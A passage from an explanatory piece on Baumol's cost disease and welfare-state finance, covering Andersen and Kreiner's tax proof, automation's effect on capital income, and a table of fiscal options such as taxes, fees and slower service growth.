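Some economists, including Baumol in the 1990s, expected the cost disease to make public spending an ever larger share of national income. The most extreme version of this prediction, in which tax rates approach 100 percent, assumes that the government provides all services and private companies make only goods, as Andersen points out in a lecture. Andersen (2016), in *Does the public sector implode from Baumol's cost disease?*, includes private services and finds that public spending then has an upper limit as a share of the economy, because services such as restaurants and hairdressers also become more expensive and keep their own share of spending.

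Andersen and Kreiner (2016), in *Baumol's cost disease and the sustainability of the welfare state*, prove that a government can maintain services and redistribution without raising taxes in a way that discourages work, if it can adjust the tax at every level of income.

Suppose people earn €100 in total, public services cost €20, and rising productivity in manufacturing raises all pay by 10 percent. The government first raises taxes to take the whole €10 gain. Everyone still has the same after-tax income for the same hours, so nobody has a reason to work less. The same services now cost €2 more, or €22, which leaves €8 of the new tax revenue. The government can return this money to taxpayers or spend it on more services, which can leave everyone better off than before.

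Average tax rates rise at every income level in the first step, and Andersen and Kreiner acknowledge that real tax systems are less flexible than the one in their proof. The proof also requires people with the same income to value public services equally, which a childless worker and a parent of four probably don't. Still, the proof shows that the cost disease alone does not make a welfare state unaffordable.

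Neither of these papers includes capital, so all income in them comes from work. Automation makes the €10 example harder to repeat. In the EU benchmark, most of the gain goes to owners of capital, and the government would have to tax them to keep everyone else from losing out. If the owners live abroad, the government may be unable to tax much of the gain. If capital cannot grow, output rises so little that there is hardly any gain to share.

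### What governments could do

The table shows roughly how large each change would have to be to cancel the 0.87-point rise in the EU benchmark. The calculations assume that people and companies don't change their behavior in response.

| Choice | Size of the change | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tax pay more | from 37.0% to 38.8% | Workers |
| Tax capital income more | from 19.6% to 21.3% | Owners, and workers if investment falls |
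| Tax consumption more | from 19.6% to 20.7% | Everyone who spends, including pensioners |
| Let services grow more slowly | by 7.3% instead of 11.3% | Pupils, patients and others who use them |
| Charge fees | about 5% of the cost of services | People who use services most |
| Let cash benefits grow more slowly | by 7% instead of 13% | Pensioners and people out of work |

Higher taxes on pay weaken the incentive to work, and Andersen notes that the damage grows faster than the tax rate. The Nordic countries paid for their welfare states partly by doubling taxes from about 25 to 50 percent of GDP after 1960, and partly because many more women took paid jobs. Neither increase can happen again on that scale.

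Higher taxes on capital would collect more of the income that automation creates, but owners can invest elsewhere, just as the city residents Baumol described could move to the suburbs. For a special tax on AI, lawmakers would also have to define AI. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites skeptics who argue that taxes on robots and automation may be hard to define, administer and justify. For example, the same program for drafting nurses' notes may help one nurse and replace another.

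Fees raise money and discourage unnecessary visits. In the studies that Andersen cites, a 1 percent increase in fees reduced the use of health services by up to 0.4 percent. But some of the people who stay away may need care, and high fees would undermine the principle of equal access. Waiting lists also limit use, but patients lose time and sometimes their health suffers.

Governments could hold down public employees' pay. This would save money immediately, but schools and hospitals would then lose staff to other employers, as Texas schools did during the oil boom.

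Raising productivity would hurt users least, provided quality did not fall. Swedish government projections suggest that public-sector productivity would have to grow by about 0.5 percent a year to pay for improving services and shorter working hours. This is possible, since Denmark measured growth of 0.8 percent a year between 2005 and 2012. Bailey, Anttiroiko and Valkama (2016), in *Application of Baumol's Cost Disease to Public Sector Services*, argue that the cost disease has become a false excuse for failing to improve. Hiring private companies may help where several compete, but in a town with room for only one hospital, it would replace a public monopoly with a private one.

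A government can also borrow, unless the law forbids it. Colombier (2017), in *The inconsistency of Baumol's cost disease with a balanced budget rule*, points out that a government under a balanced budget rule must either cut the affected services or break the rule. Borrowing postpones the choice and adds interest payments, which the primary deficit excludes.

Keeping services fixed improves the budget most in the EU benchmark, but private consumption then grows by 17 percent while schools and hospitals offer no more than before. Van der Ploeg (2007), in *Sustainable Social Spending and Stagnant Public Services*, calls this kind of outcome "private affluence and public squalor." Families who can afford it may turn to private schools and clinics. Andersen warns that if services fall further and further short of what people expect, support for the taxes that fund them could eventually weaken.
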